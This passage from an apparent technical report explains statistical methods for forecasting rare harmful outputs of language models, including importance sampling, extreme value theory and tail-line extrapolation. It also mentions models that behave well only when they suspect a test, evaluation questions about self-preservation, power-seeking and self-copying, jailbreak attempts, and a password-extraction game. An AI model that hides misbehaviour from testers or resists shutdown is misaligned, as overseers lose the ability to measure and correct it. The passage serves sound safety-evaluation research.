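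The comparison doesn't reach far into the tail. When the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a brute-force test of 10,000 answers contains one failure on average, and a single failure is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The researchers left out requests for which brute force found no failures, so their smallest estimates are unconfirmed. These include 1 in 8 million for Llama-3.1-8B in their rewording experiment and 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on another request. For that second request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, yet the model gave a harmful answer to one rewording 14% of the time. The zero probably means that the variant gave no harmful answers, or only ones that the original model had no measurable chance of giving.

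The method has other limits. Testers need the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to make the variant and calculate the probabilities, so an outside evaluator would usually need the developer's cooperation. A judge model labels the answers, and the correction doesn't remove its mistakes. The tests covered only single prompts to models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and longer conversations but haven't tried them. Longer outputs would also mean more factors in each correction weight.

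The variant also has to fail in the same way as the original. A variant that refuses less often is useful for measuring how often a model helps with harmful requests. But the medication assistant's failures are mistakes about doses and drug combinations, and the company would learn little about them from a variant that makes different mistakes.

The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need an altered model. According to Angell and colleagues, it takes a random walk through complete answers and uses a judge's score to favour the unusual ones. This is more general because it works for anything a judge can score. But the experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple children's stories, so they don't show how well the method would estimate rare safety failures.

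### Estimating failures without finding any

Importance sampling still depends on finding failures. An alternative is to examine the model's internal calculations on ordinary inputs and extrapolate to inputs where it would fail. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on very small models with one, two or four layers. As a stand-in for failure, they picked a particular word or word fragment and asked how often the model would choose it next after a random input.

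The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities of the target words, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then limited each method to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once.

One kind of importance sampling raises the probability of each input word according to how strongly that word alone pushes the model towards the target. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one word at a time, so it can account for combinations of words. In tests, the first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

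The main extrapolation method records the model's final internal state for each input and splits it into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target word. This assumes the two parts vary independently. A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target word's score and the highest score.

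Both kinds of importance sampling beat both kinds of extrapolation. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number every time. However, before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the methods' estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero. Nobody could make that adjustment for a system whose failure rate is unknown.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest words, which a tail-depth score would turn into infinite reliability. Extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest words. The paper's own method, which applies the round-by-round approach of Eshra and colleagues to internal states, was closer on average but varied more from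 word to word.

The ranking depended on how they penalized errors. Their method beat or tied with extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, but extrapolation won when underestimates were penalized much more, because it errs on the high side. Penalizing underestimates more seems more suitable for a safety claim, since a company that overestimates its failure rate will at worst do some unnecessary work.

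There are also failures that no search could find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Finding an input that produces one particular code is practically impossible, but treating the codes as random gives an estimate of how likely that code is.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their comparison, argues for using such estimates in AI safety. The main worry is a system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test and causes harm later. It might mistake a test for real use so rarely that testers never catch it. But if researchers could see which internal features lead to a catastrophic action, they could estimate the probability of that action without ever observing it. In the essay's illustration, a catastrophe requires 20 features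 to be active at once. If each is active on 1 input in 100, independently of the others, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 10⁴⁰.

The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that the features are independent. If they tend to occur together, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100. The essay gives a simple example of the problem, in which a network calculates the same complicated yes-or-no answer twice and checks whether the two results match. They always do, but a method that models each layer separately treats them as two independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

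The Alignment Research Center acknowledged in 2024 that its methods hadn't yet beaten importance sampling. It also accepts that accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general, and hopes for estimates good enough to reveal deliberate misbehaviour. Parulekar and Liu mention later work on wide networks with random weights, where such calculations can outperform ordinary sampling, including for rare events. Trained language models are much harder to analyse, so for now a developer reporting a tail-depth score needs a method that finds failures.

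### When the proposal misses a region

The most dangerous error in importance sampling is using a proposal that leaves out a whole group of failures, because the estimate can still look very precise. Suppose the medication company's proposal covers kinds A and B as well as possible but never produces a kind C question. After 10 million questions, the estimate would be about 2 in a million, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 2.7 in a million. The true rate is about 3.5 times the estimate.

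Giving kind C a tiny probability satisfies the condition for an unbiased estimate but hardly helps. If one question in a million is of kind C, a kind C failure has a weight of 100. About 95% of tests with a million questions would contain no such failure, and their estimates would again average 2 in a million. In the remaining tests, kind C failures would add at least 100 in a million to the estimate, and the assistant would seem to have about four nines. The estimates are right on average, but a company that runs one test will probably get an estimate that is too low.

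Testers should therefore look at the weights before trusting the interval. One check is how much of the estimate comes from the single heaviest failure. In the test with equal numbers of each kind, a kind A failure would typically make up 94% of the total, which shows that the estimate depends on one lucky or unlucky draw. A related figure is the effective number of failures:

effective number = (sum of the failures' weights)² / sum of their squared weights

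If 500 failures have an effective number of two, the estimate is about as reliable as a count of two.

These checks only work for failures that turned up. Another check is to average the weights of all the draws, including the successes, which should give 1 if the proposal covers the whole base distribution. If the proposal leaves out kind C, the expected average is 0.9999. After 10 million questions, the sampling error is nearly as large as that shortfall, so the company would have no reason to be suspicious.

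Several independent searches are more likely to reveal a gap than one. One team might start from reports of medication errors and another from a database of drug interactions. If the first finds 40 failure patterns, the second finds 30 and they have 24 in common, a standard calculation from wildlife surveys estimates the total at 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four remain. This assumes that all patterns are equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. If both teams used a list without transplant drugs, they would agree closely and miss the same failures. The calculation doesn't measure how often the missing patterns occur.

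The most dependable check is to draw a share of the questions from the base distribution, as in the last step of the cross-entropy method. If the company drew 10% of its 10 million questions this way, they would include about 100 kind C questions and about five kind C failures, and the chance of seeing at least one failure would be over 99%. Each failure would have a weight of 10, so the standard error would rise to 2.3 in a million, nearly three times that of an ordinary test of the same size. The company would see from the wide interval that the estimate was poor, and it could add kind C to the proposal and run the test again.

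This check has the same limit as ordinary testing. If m unaltered draws contain no failure from outside the regions the proposal covers, then by the 3/n rule such failures occur in at most 3/m of scenarios, with 95% confidence. Suppose the company has measured a rate of 2 in a million for kinds A and B and wants to claim five nines overall. It must then show that all other failures add no more than 8 in a million, which takes 375,000 questions drawn from the base distribution without a new kind of failure. Importance sampling can measure the known failures with far fewer questions, but the company still needs those 375,000 to bound the rest.

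## Extrapolating beyond the rarest observed scenario

Ordinary testing and importance sampling can estimate a failure rate only if some tests fail. A tester who has seen no failures can still measure how quickly the risk score rises towards the rarest tested scenarios, and assume that it keeps rising in the same way beyond them. Hydrologists similarly use a century of river levels to estimate the height of a 1-in-1,000-year flood. Extreme value theory, the mathematics behind such estimates, shows that the tails of very different distributions tend towards a few shapes. If testers know the shape, a small number of high scores may be enough to estimate the rest of the tail.

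### The three shapes of a tail

Suppose testers draw n scenarios, write down the highest risk score, and repeat this many times with new scenarios. The highest scores have a distribution of their own. As n grows, and after a suitable shift and rescaling, that distribution can settle only into this form:

P(rescaled maximum ≤ x) = exp[−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)]

ξ is the tail index. When it is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution, and the tail falls off roughly exponentially. A positive index gives the Fréchet distribution, whose tail falls off as a power law, so the next record can be far above the last one. A negative index gives the Weibull distribution, in which scores have an upper limit. For some distributions, the rescaled maxima don't converge to any of these three, but for most well-known distributions they do, according to Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in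 *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*.

Keeping only the highest score from each batch wastes data, so testers often use every score above a high threshold u instead. The amount by which these scores exceed u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, with the same tail index and a scale σ:

P(score > u + y, given that score > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

If one scenario in n₀ scores above u, solving for the tail quantile gives:

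Q(n) ≈ u + (σ/ξ) × [(n/n₀)^ξ − 1]

When ξ is zero, this becomes u + σ ln(n/n₀), where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows how far above the threshold the quantile lies when one scenario in 100 exceeds the threshold and σ is 1:

| Tail index | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (bounded) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0 (exponential) | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 (power law) | 4.3 | 18 | 61 |

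The highest and lowest forecasts differ about threefold at 1 in 1,000 and about thirtyfold at 1 in 100,000, so a long extrapolation depends heavily on the tail index.

Estimating the index takes a lot of data. With k scores above the threshold, the standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models' indices with 80% probability takes at least 1,570 such scores from each model, or about 31,400 prompts per model if the threshold is the 95th percentile. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to a small Qwen model's inputs seemed to raise its index from 0.69 to 0.97, but with 30,000 prompts the two values were 0.907 and 0.916.

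The index also depends on the scale testers use for the score. Zhou had a classifier rate the toxicity of four models' responses from 0 to 1. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the estimated indices were between 0.91 and 1.21. Indices in that range would mean that the scores had no upper limit, but they cannot exceed 1. Moving the threshold to the 99th percentile changed one model's index from 1.21 to −1.01. Zhou then converted each score s to ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit, and the estimates at the 99th percentile all fell between −0.18 and 0.

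A low threshold leaves more scores to fit than a high one, but it includes ordinary scores that don't follow the tail's shape.

All these formulas assume that the scenarios are independent draws from a single distribution. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025), a paper on extreme rainfall in climate simulations, describes this assumption and the focus on one variable at a time as the theory's main restrictions. Near-duplicate prompts violate the independence assumption, as they do in ordinary testing.

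The scores must also vary fairly smoothly near the top. The medication assistant's scores don't, because each question has one of only three risks. Any large enough batch therefore has the same maximum, 1 in 20, and rescaling can't turn a constant into one of the three shapes. In this section, we assume instead that the assistant's risk varies continuously across questions.

### Fitting a line to the ten riskiest prompts

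Jones and colleagues turned this theory into a forecasting method for language models. It has six steps:

1. Draw a test set of m prompts from the distribution expected in deployment.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, p.
3. Convert p to an elicitation score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit.
4. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The i-th highest gets a survival value S of i/(m + 1). With 1,000 prompts, the highest score therefore stands for about 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest for about 1 in 100.
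5. Fit a straight line to the ten points by ordinary least squares: ln S = a × score + b. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
6. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in n reaches, where S = 1/n, and convert that score back to a probability.

Writing Q(n) for the score in step 6, the last two steps give:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

p = exp(−exp(−Q(n)))

The published equation has a minus sign in front of b, which appears to be a mistake because it doesn't follow from the line above. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct form. They also worked out the rule in step 4 from a published graph, because the original text doesn't state it.

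A straight line on this scale has a simple meaning. Each time prompts become ten times rarer, −ln p shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the medication company finds that the 1-in-100 question has a risk of 1 in a million, and the 1-in-1,000 question has a risk of 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p has halved, from 13.8 to 6.9, and the forecast is that it will keep halving. (A real fit would use ten points, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.)

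| Rarity of the question | −ln p | Risk | Risk if the first value is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.5 | 3% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7 | 18% | 8% |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | 0.86 | 42% | 22% |

In the formula, a is −3.32 and b is −13.33. With the misprinted sign, the forecast for the 1-in-10,000 question would be 99.9% instead of 3%.

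The last column shows how much the forecast depends on the measurements. If the 1-in-100 question is ten times as risky as the company thought, the forecast for the 1-in-a-million question falls from 42% to 22%. The higher measured risk lowers the forecast because the forecast depends on how steeply the risk rises, and the rise is now less steep.

The same line gives a tail-depth score. With a limit of 10%, the crossing point is one question in 38,000 for the original measurements, a depth of 4.6. With the changed value, it is one in about 140,000, a depth of 5.2. The company can calculate either depth without having seen a question with a risk above 1 in 1,000.

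### Why a straight line

Rescaling the score changes the meaning of an extrapolated quantile, but not of an observed one, because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. If the company extrapolated p itself from the same two measurements, the risk would rise by about 0.001 with each tenfold step, and the 1-in-a-million question would have a risk of only 0.4%. If it extrapolated ln p, the risk would rise 1,000-fold with each step, reaching 100% at 1 in 10,000 and an impossible 100,000% at the next step.

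The double logarithm keeps every forecast between 0 and 100%, but an assessor who uses it must assume that risk approaches 100% as prompts become rarer. That may be reasonable for attempts to get past a model's refusals, where some wording may nearly always work. It is less obviously right for medication advice, where even the hardest question might draw a harmful answer only one time in 20.

A straight line corresponds to a tail index of zero on the elicitation-score scale. Jones and colleagues justify assuming a straight line partly by analogy with training. When developers train a language model with more computation, the logarithm of its average error falls along a roughly straight line. Drawing more prompts in search of the worst one is a little like further training, so the worst prompt's score might follow a straight line too. They offer this as intuition, and extreme value theory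 doesn't establish that the line is straight, since it allows all three shapes.

A tail index of zero also does not guarantee a straight line at the depths a test can reach. A bell curve, for example, has an index of zero, but its log survival keeps bending downwards. A bell curve through the company's two measurements would give a risk of about 22% for the 1-in-a-million question, about half the straight line's forecast.

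Ten scores are far too few to check the index. The formula that Zhou uses would give it a standard error of about 0.3. With the same scale at the 1-in-1,000 question, a true index of 0.3 would raise the forecast for the 1-in-a-million question from 42% to 99%, and a true index of −0.3 would lower it to 6%. The method therefore relies on evidence that straight lines have worked for other prompts and models.

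### How accurate the forecasts were

That evidence comes mainly from experiments on ten chemical and nine biological substances, all dangerous. Jones and colleagues started from their 100,000 model-written prompts for each substance and removed any that contained a key term from the answer. They divided the rest into test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 to represent deployment. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

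For comparison, the researchers also fitted a bell curve to all the elicitation scores in each test set, an approach they call the log-normal method. The curve mostly reflects the ordinary prompts, because there are many more of them.

A second group of experiments used 100,000 system prompts as the scenarios. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. Each prompt told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be an assistant in some field, such as sales or medicine, with a particular tone. The model then answered two-option questions in which one option was misaligned, such as resisting a temporary shutdown. Of these questions, 41 were about seeking power, 33 about self-preservation and 33 about copying itself or important information elsewhere.

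The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten:

| What the researchers forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: risk of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances: share of prompts above a limit | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous substances: chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
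| Misaligned choices: risk of the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, which is large but smaller than the log-normal method's 2.4, a factor of 250. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the straight line's average error for the worst prompt from about 2.0 to 1.3, but barely changed the log-normal error, which went from 2.4 to 2.3.

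The average combines good forecasts with very bad ones. Of the straight-line forecasts for the worst prompt, 72% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Since the average error was 1.7, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Jones and colleagues highlight the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, of which 86% were within a factor of ten. However, 100,000 prompts are enough for only one such forecast per substance and model, so this percentage is probably based on about 76 forecasts.

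The straight-line method underestimated the worst prompt's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method and about half the time for an unbiased method. Overestimating is the better error for a safety claim, but the researchers also report that the overestimate tends to grow with the length of the forecast.

The share of prompts above a limit is the closest of these measures to a tail-depth score, because its logarithm is the depth. The researchers used limits from 10% to 90% and made forecasts only when fewer than one prompt in m exceeded the limit. An average error of 0.8 means that when the reported depth is 5, the true depth might well be 4.2 or 5.8. The log-normal method would have been off by nearly four units, which makes it useless for this purpose.

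When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from many test sets, the straight line's error halved to 0.38. About half of the original error therefore came from which prompts happened to be in the test set. An assessor with only one test set can't average forecasts this way, but could reduce this part of the error by testing more prompts.

The results for misaligned choices look much more accurate, partly because the probabilities were larger. A model that already picks the misaligned option 80% of the time can't become much more likely to pick it. Forecasts matter most when no system prompt in the test set gives the misaligned option a probability above 50%. In those cases, the straight-line method was off by an average of 0.19 powers of ten and the log-normal method by 0.28. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into a single score, the two methods performed about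 equally well.

They also used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attacks, one that needed less compute per prompt and could write many, and one that needed more and could write fewer. Choosing by forecast identified the more effective option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options' worst-prompt risks differed more than 100-fold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. This seems a sensible use for the method at its current accuracy, since a wrong forecast only wastes some computation.

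### What counted as harm

In most of the substance experiments, Jones and colleagues wrote one harmful sentence for each substance and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, but it misses every other wording of the same information and doesn't measure whether the model gave useful instructions. For the share of prompts above a limit, they used the probability of a key word after the model had written the beginning of the sentence. Those probabilities are higher, but an attacker could exploit them only by supplying the opening words of the model's response, which not every service allows.

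In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, the researchers drew at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts per substance and counted the answers that contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts of the worst prompt's risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no prompt would be worse than the worst one in the test set. When the highest risk was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted this increase 75% of the time.

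These forecasts were also shorter, extending to at most 10,000 prompts. The researchers included only substances for which the highest risk among the first 100 prompts was below 50%, because developers would want forecasts in those cases. The key word is still an imperfect sign of harm, because a model could mention it while refusing. Angell and colleagues, like Parulekar and Liu, suggest that their less computationally demanding estimates of rare-event probabilities could supply better inputs for forecasts.

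All the Claude models in these experiments date from 2024. Many current models reason at length before they answer, so the probability of a given sentence depends on that reasoning. A single pass no longer gives that probability, and testers would have to estimate it by sampling many chains of reasoning for each prompt.

### Longer forecasts and later tests

The experiments extrapolated by at most about three powers of ten. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion would cover six, and even the medication assistant's 10 million questions a day would require four. Jones and colleagues argue that a forecast for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation on their graph. Such forecasts are hard to check before release, because that would mean scoring millions or billions of prompts.

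They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, so the results show how well the method works on more prompts but not on prompts from a different source. They suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the highest elicitation probability seen so far to judge how much longer a deployment can run at low risk. New prompts would gradually replace the original test set.

In 2026, Angell and colleagues tested a related kind of prediction, using a judge model's verdicts in place of fixed sentences. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, tested 30% of them, and used the scores to predict how likely the worst prompt among the rest was to exceed various levels of risk. The predictions were reliable, but they came directly from the observed scores, with no fitted tail. This method gives zero probability to any risk above the highest one observed in the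 test, so its success doesn't show that extrapolation works.

Another way to extrapolate is over repeated attempts at the same requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success per attempt varies between harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that resist every attempt then shrinks as a power of the number of attempts:

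share resisting N attempts ≈ share resisting n attempts × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from fitting the curve to the results of the first n attempts. If 40% of requests resist 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% will resist 1,000. Forecasts of the success rate after 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. This suits the attack budgets discussed earlier, but it extrapolates only tenfold. It also depends on the requests with the lowest chance of success, since those are the ones still resisting after many attempts, whereas Jones and colleagues' method depends on the opposite end of the distribution. If some requests can never succeed, the formula will eventually overestimate the risk.

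Schwarzer and Niekum came closest to repeating the original forecasts independently. They left out the dangerous substances because replicating that part would have meant releasing material that could help people cause harm. Instead, they used real prompts labelled toxic in the WildChat collection and based the risk score on the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The straight line underestimated the highest risk for all eleven.

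## How extrapolation fails and how to detect it

A straight-line forecast can miss because the test happened to draw unusual prompts, because the tail bends, or because the system later meets a kind of scenario that the test didn't contain. Schwarzer and Niekum write the error as a sum of these effects:

forecast − actual highest score ≈ sampling noise + curvature − gap from a missing kind

A positive total means the forecast was too high. The approximation works for tails that bend gently. For power-law tails and tails with an upper limit, the part it leaves out can be as large as the noise.

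### Noise, curvature and missing kinds

Sampling noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from the scale of the scores, and on average it makes the forecast too high. Jones and colleagues' method places the highest of 1,000 test scores at depth 3, but its true depth varies from test to test and averages about 3.25, so the fitted line rises too steeply. Even if the tail is straight, a forecast for 100,000 prompts from a test of 1,000 would on average equal the highest score expected among about 460,000 prompts. This bias may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts for the worst prompt were more often too high than too low.

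Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias, but individual forecasts still vary widely. With 44 test prompts and 891 in deployment, the typical error on a perfectly straight tail is as large as the change in score when prompts become 25 times rarer. No method that uses only the same ten scores and works the same way in any units could reduce the mean squared error by more than about half.

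Curvature makes the line overshoot if scores rise more and more slowly as scenarios become rarer, as in a bell curve, and fall short if they rise faster and faster. The size of this effect depends on the model and the risk score.

A missing kind of scenario makes the forecast too low, which is the dangerous direction. If the kind makes up a share ε of all scenarios, the chance that M test scenarios contain none of it while N scenarios in use contain at least one is:

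(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

Suppose the medication company tests 1,000 questions and then answers 100,000. Kind C has a share of 1 in 10,000, so there is a 90% chance that the test includes no questions of that kind. In that case, the ten highest scores will all come from kind B, which makes up about ten of the test questions. Assume kind B's risks vary smoothly, so that the line has a trend to fit, with a risk of 1 in 20,000 for the 1-in-100 question and 1 in 5,000 for the 1-in-1,000 question. The line then predicts that the worst of 100,000 questions has a risk of about 1 in 540, but the true risk is 1 in 20. If the company sets its limit at 1%, it will report a depth of 7.1, but the true depth is 4.

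If one kind C question does turn up in the test, the forecast is too high instead of too low. That single high score tilts the line so much that the predicted risk for the worst of 100,000 questions rises to over 80%. Two equally careful tests could therefore give forecasts of 0.2% and over 80% when the actual risk is 5%.

### How far off the forecasts were

Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly drew 44 test prompts from toxic WildChat prompts and forecast the highest risk in deployments of various sizes. The median forecast was too low at some deployment size for each of the eleven models. At each model's worst deployment size, the shortfall ranged from 5-fold for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 246-fold for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, with no consistent trend across model sizes. Jones and colleagues never used fewer than 100 test prompts, so this was a harder test of their method.

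Forecasts from larger test sets can also be far too low. In one case, the researchers fitted the line to the 50 highest of 250 scores from the smallest Qwen3 model. The worst of 2,050 further prompts had a 3.2% chance of drawing a response that began with an offensive word, but the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). The researchers chose this case to illustrate a large error, and its shortfall was the ninth largest among 40 sets of prompts.

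On a broader selection of WildChat conversations, forecasts of response length and of a classifier's toxicity rating were too high on average, apparently because those scores level off deeper in the tail than the test reaches. Forecasts of the offensive-word score were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000, although the deployment was ten times the size of the test in both cases. Because the error can go in either direction, an assessor can't fix it by adding a standard safety margin.

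### Training a model to have a predictable tail

If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method can recover what is missing. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead:

1. Split a large set of prompts at random into a small test part and a large part that stands for deployment.
2. Fit the line to the test part and forecast the highest scores in the deployment part.
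3. Adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast, blocking any adjustment that would work by raising a prompt's risk score.
4. Repeat with a new random split, penalizing changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

One experiment used a password game. The model's instructions contain a password that it must never reveal, and each user prompt tries to extract it. The risk score depends on the probability that the reply begins with the password. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a search algorithm had optimized against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while the 891 deployment prompts usually contained at least one.

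On passwords that the model hadn't seen in training, the forecasts' squared error fell about 60-fold on average. The typical forecast had been off by a factor of 57 and was now off by less than a factor of 2. Training the model simply not to leak, or correcting the original forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error less than sixfold. But both kinds of training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts improved for a risk that had become negligible.

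In the simulated grid, the rare kind of task was a layout full of traps, which made up 0.15% of tasks. The new method reduced the squared error 14-fold, about the same as the 15-fold reduction from ordinary training for better results. When the researchers also corrected the forecasts afterwards, the reduction was 52-fold with the new method and 26-fold with ordinary training. The new method also reduced the agent's worst regret more, to 1/3.5 of its original value, compared with 1/2.6 for ordinary training.

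The block in step 3 matters because a model can also become more predictable by failing more often. An early version of the password experiment had no block and used the same split throughout. The forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. Adding the block but keeping the fixed split made the model much safer and the forecast worse, with a squared error of 6.4. Only the version with both the block and new splits improved both safety and the forecast.

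The first attempt to train on toxic WildChat prompts improved the forecasts in all 12 runs, but the models collapsed. In the runs that the researchers checked, most replies consisted of asterisks. The penalty on changes to ordinary behaviour covered only the point where the model starts its reasoning, so it missed the damage to the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error 3.2-fold and left 79 of 80 ordinary replies normal. It brought the forecast in the 1.8-orders case to within 0.3 orders of magnitude.

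The password score covers only the start of a reply, so a model could lower its score by revealing the password a few words later. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model and searched the full text. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, and in 170 of these it appeared only after the opening word. The trained model leaked it in none. This makes widespread evasion of the score unlikely, but even if all the replies were independent, it would only show that the leak rate is below about 1 in 2,700.

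### Whether a trained-in straight tail is evidence

The argument for accepting such a tail is that a forecast is about the system a company will release, however the company produced it. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the improvement on new passwords. In a harder version of the game, training also made forecasts more accurate for five methods that it hadn't used, reducing their squared errors by factors of 153 to 632 at two model sizes. This suggests that the tail itself became more regular, at least for the kinds of prompt in the experiment.

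But the training data included the rare attacks, which is how training could bring their scores into line. A medication company that had never thought of transplant patients would train on kinds A and B, get a straight tail and still miss kind C. A straight tail would also be less informative than before, because the company had trained for it. The method also needs large sets of scored prompts, so it seems most useful to a developer that already has them and expects to make many forecasts from small new tests.

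A tail that is straight because of training is good evidence about the kinds of scenario the training covered, but very little evidence about others. An assessor should ask whether the developer trained against the forecast. If so, the assessor should repeat the forecast with fresh scenarios and check the system with a risk score that the training didn't use.

### Tail shapes that disappeared on closer inspection

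The straight-line method assumes the tail's shape. Estimating the shape from data avoids that assumption, but the estimate can easily mislead, as Zhou's toxicity study shows. Zhou asked whether two language models could have the same average score and the same average over the worst tenth of responses, but different tail indices. If so, comparing tail indices would reveal a difference in risk that simpler measures miss.

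The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. Each wrote continuations for 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard toxicity benchmark. Zhou scored the results in two ways, with a toxicity classifier and with a "surprise" score that measures how improbable another language model finds the text. Before the main runs, Zhou set five checks that any claimed difference between two models had to pass:

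| Check | Toxicity classifier | Surprise score |
|---|---|---|
| The averages match | Three of six pairs passed | Nearly every pair failed this check or the next |
| The averages over the worst tenth match | One of those three pairs passed | See above |
| At least 500 scores lie above the threshold | The 2,000-prompt pilot failed, with 100 | Passed at the 95th percentile |
| The fitted curve matches the scores | Three of four models failed at first; all passed at the 99th percentile after rescaling | Every model failed at every threshold tried |
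| The index stays steady when the threshold moves by two percentage points | The one apparent difference failed | Not reached |

Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B appeared to differ at only one of five thresholds, the 97th percentile, where their indices were 0.139 apart and their confidence intervals didn't overlap. A researcher who had looked only at that threshold could have published the difference as a discovery. At the 99th percentile, the gap was 0.095 and the intervals overlapped.

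The surprise score failed for a different reason. Its highest values came from stray fragments of JavaScript, website boilerplate and leftover end-of-text markers, which have little in common with one another or with ordinary prose. Zhou concludes that the tail mixed different kinds of text, so a single curve couldn't describe it.

These results are better evidence that tail indices are fragile than that the models' tails are alike. Only one pair of models qualified for the comparison, and its gap of 0.095 was just under the 0.10 Zhou required. The 99th percentile leaves about 300 of 30,000 scores, fewer than the study's minimum, and stability can't be tested there because the test would need a 101st percentile. The stability check is also so strict that, by the standard-error formula Zhou uses, two models with perfectly exponential tails would fail it at the 97th percentile about half the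 time.

### Checking a fitted tail

An assessor can begin by varying the threshold, or the number of high scores in the fit. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 ways of choosing it. If the forecast drifts steadily as the threshold rises, the tail probably bends. Plotting the forecast as well as the tail index is useful because the two can behave differently. In Belzile and Davison's example of summer rainfall in Padua, standard estimates of the index changed considerably with the threshold, but those of the 100-year rainfall hardly changed.

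A steady plot is only weakly reassuring, because neighbouring thresholds share most of their data. *Estimation of tail risk measures in finance* (2024) also warns that several thresholds can meet the usual visual guidelines and still give very different extrapolations.

The next check is to fit several curves to the same scores, such as a straight line, a bell curve and a generalised Pareto distribution. For the medication company's two measurements in the previous section, the line's forecast for the 1-in-a-million question was about twice the bell curve's. A gap like this shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve. With little data, a goodness-of-fit test may not help choose between them. Zhou's 2,000-prompt pilot passed its fit test in all four conditions, although the difference it seemed to show almost vanished with more prompts. Even if all the curves agree, they may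 all be wrong, because fitting any of them assumes that the same smooth tail continues beyond the data.

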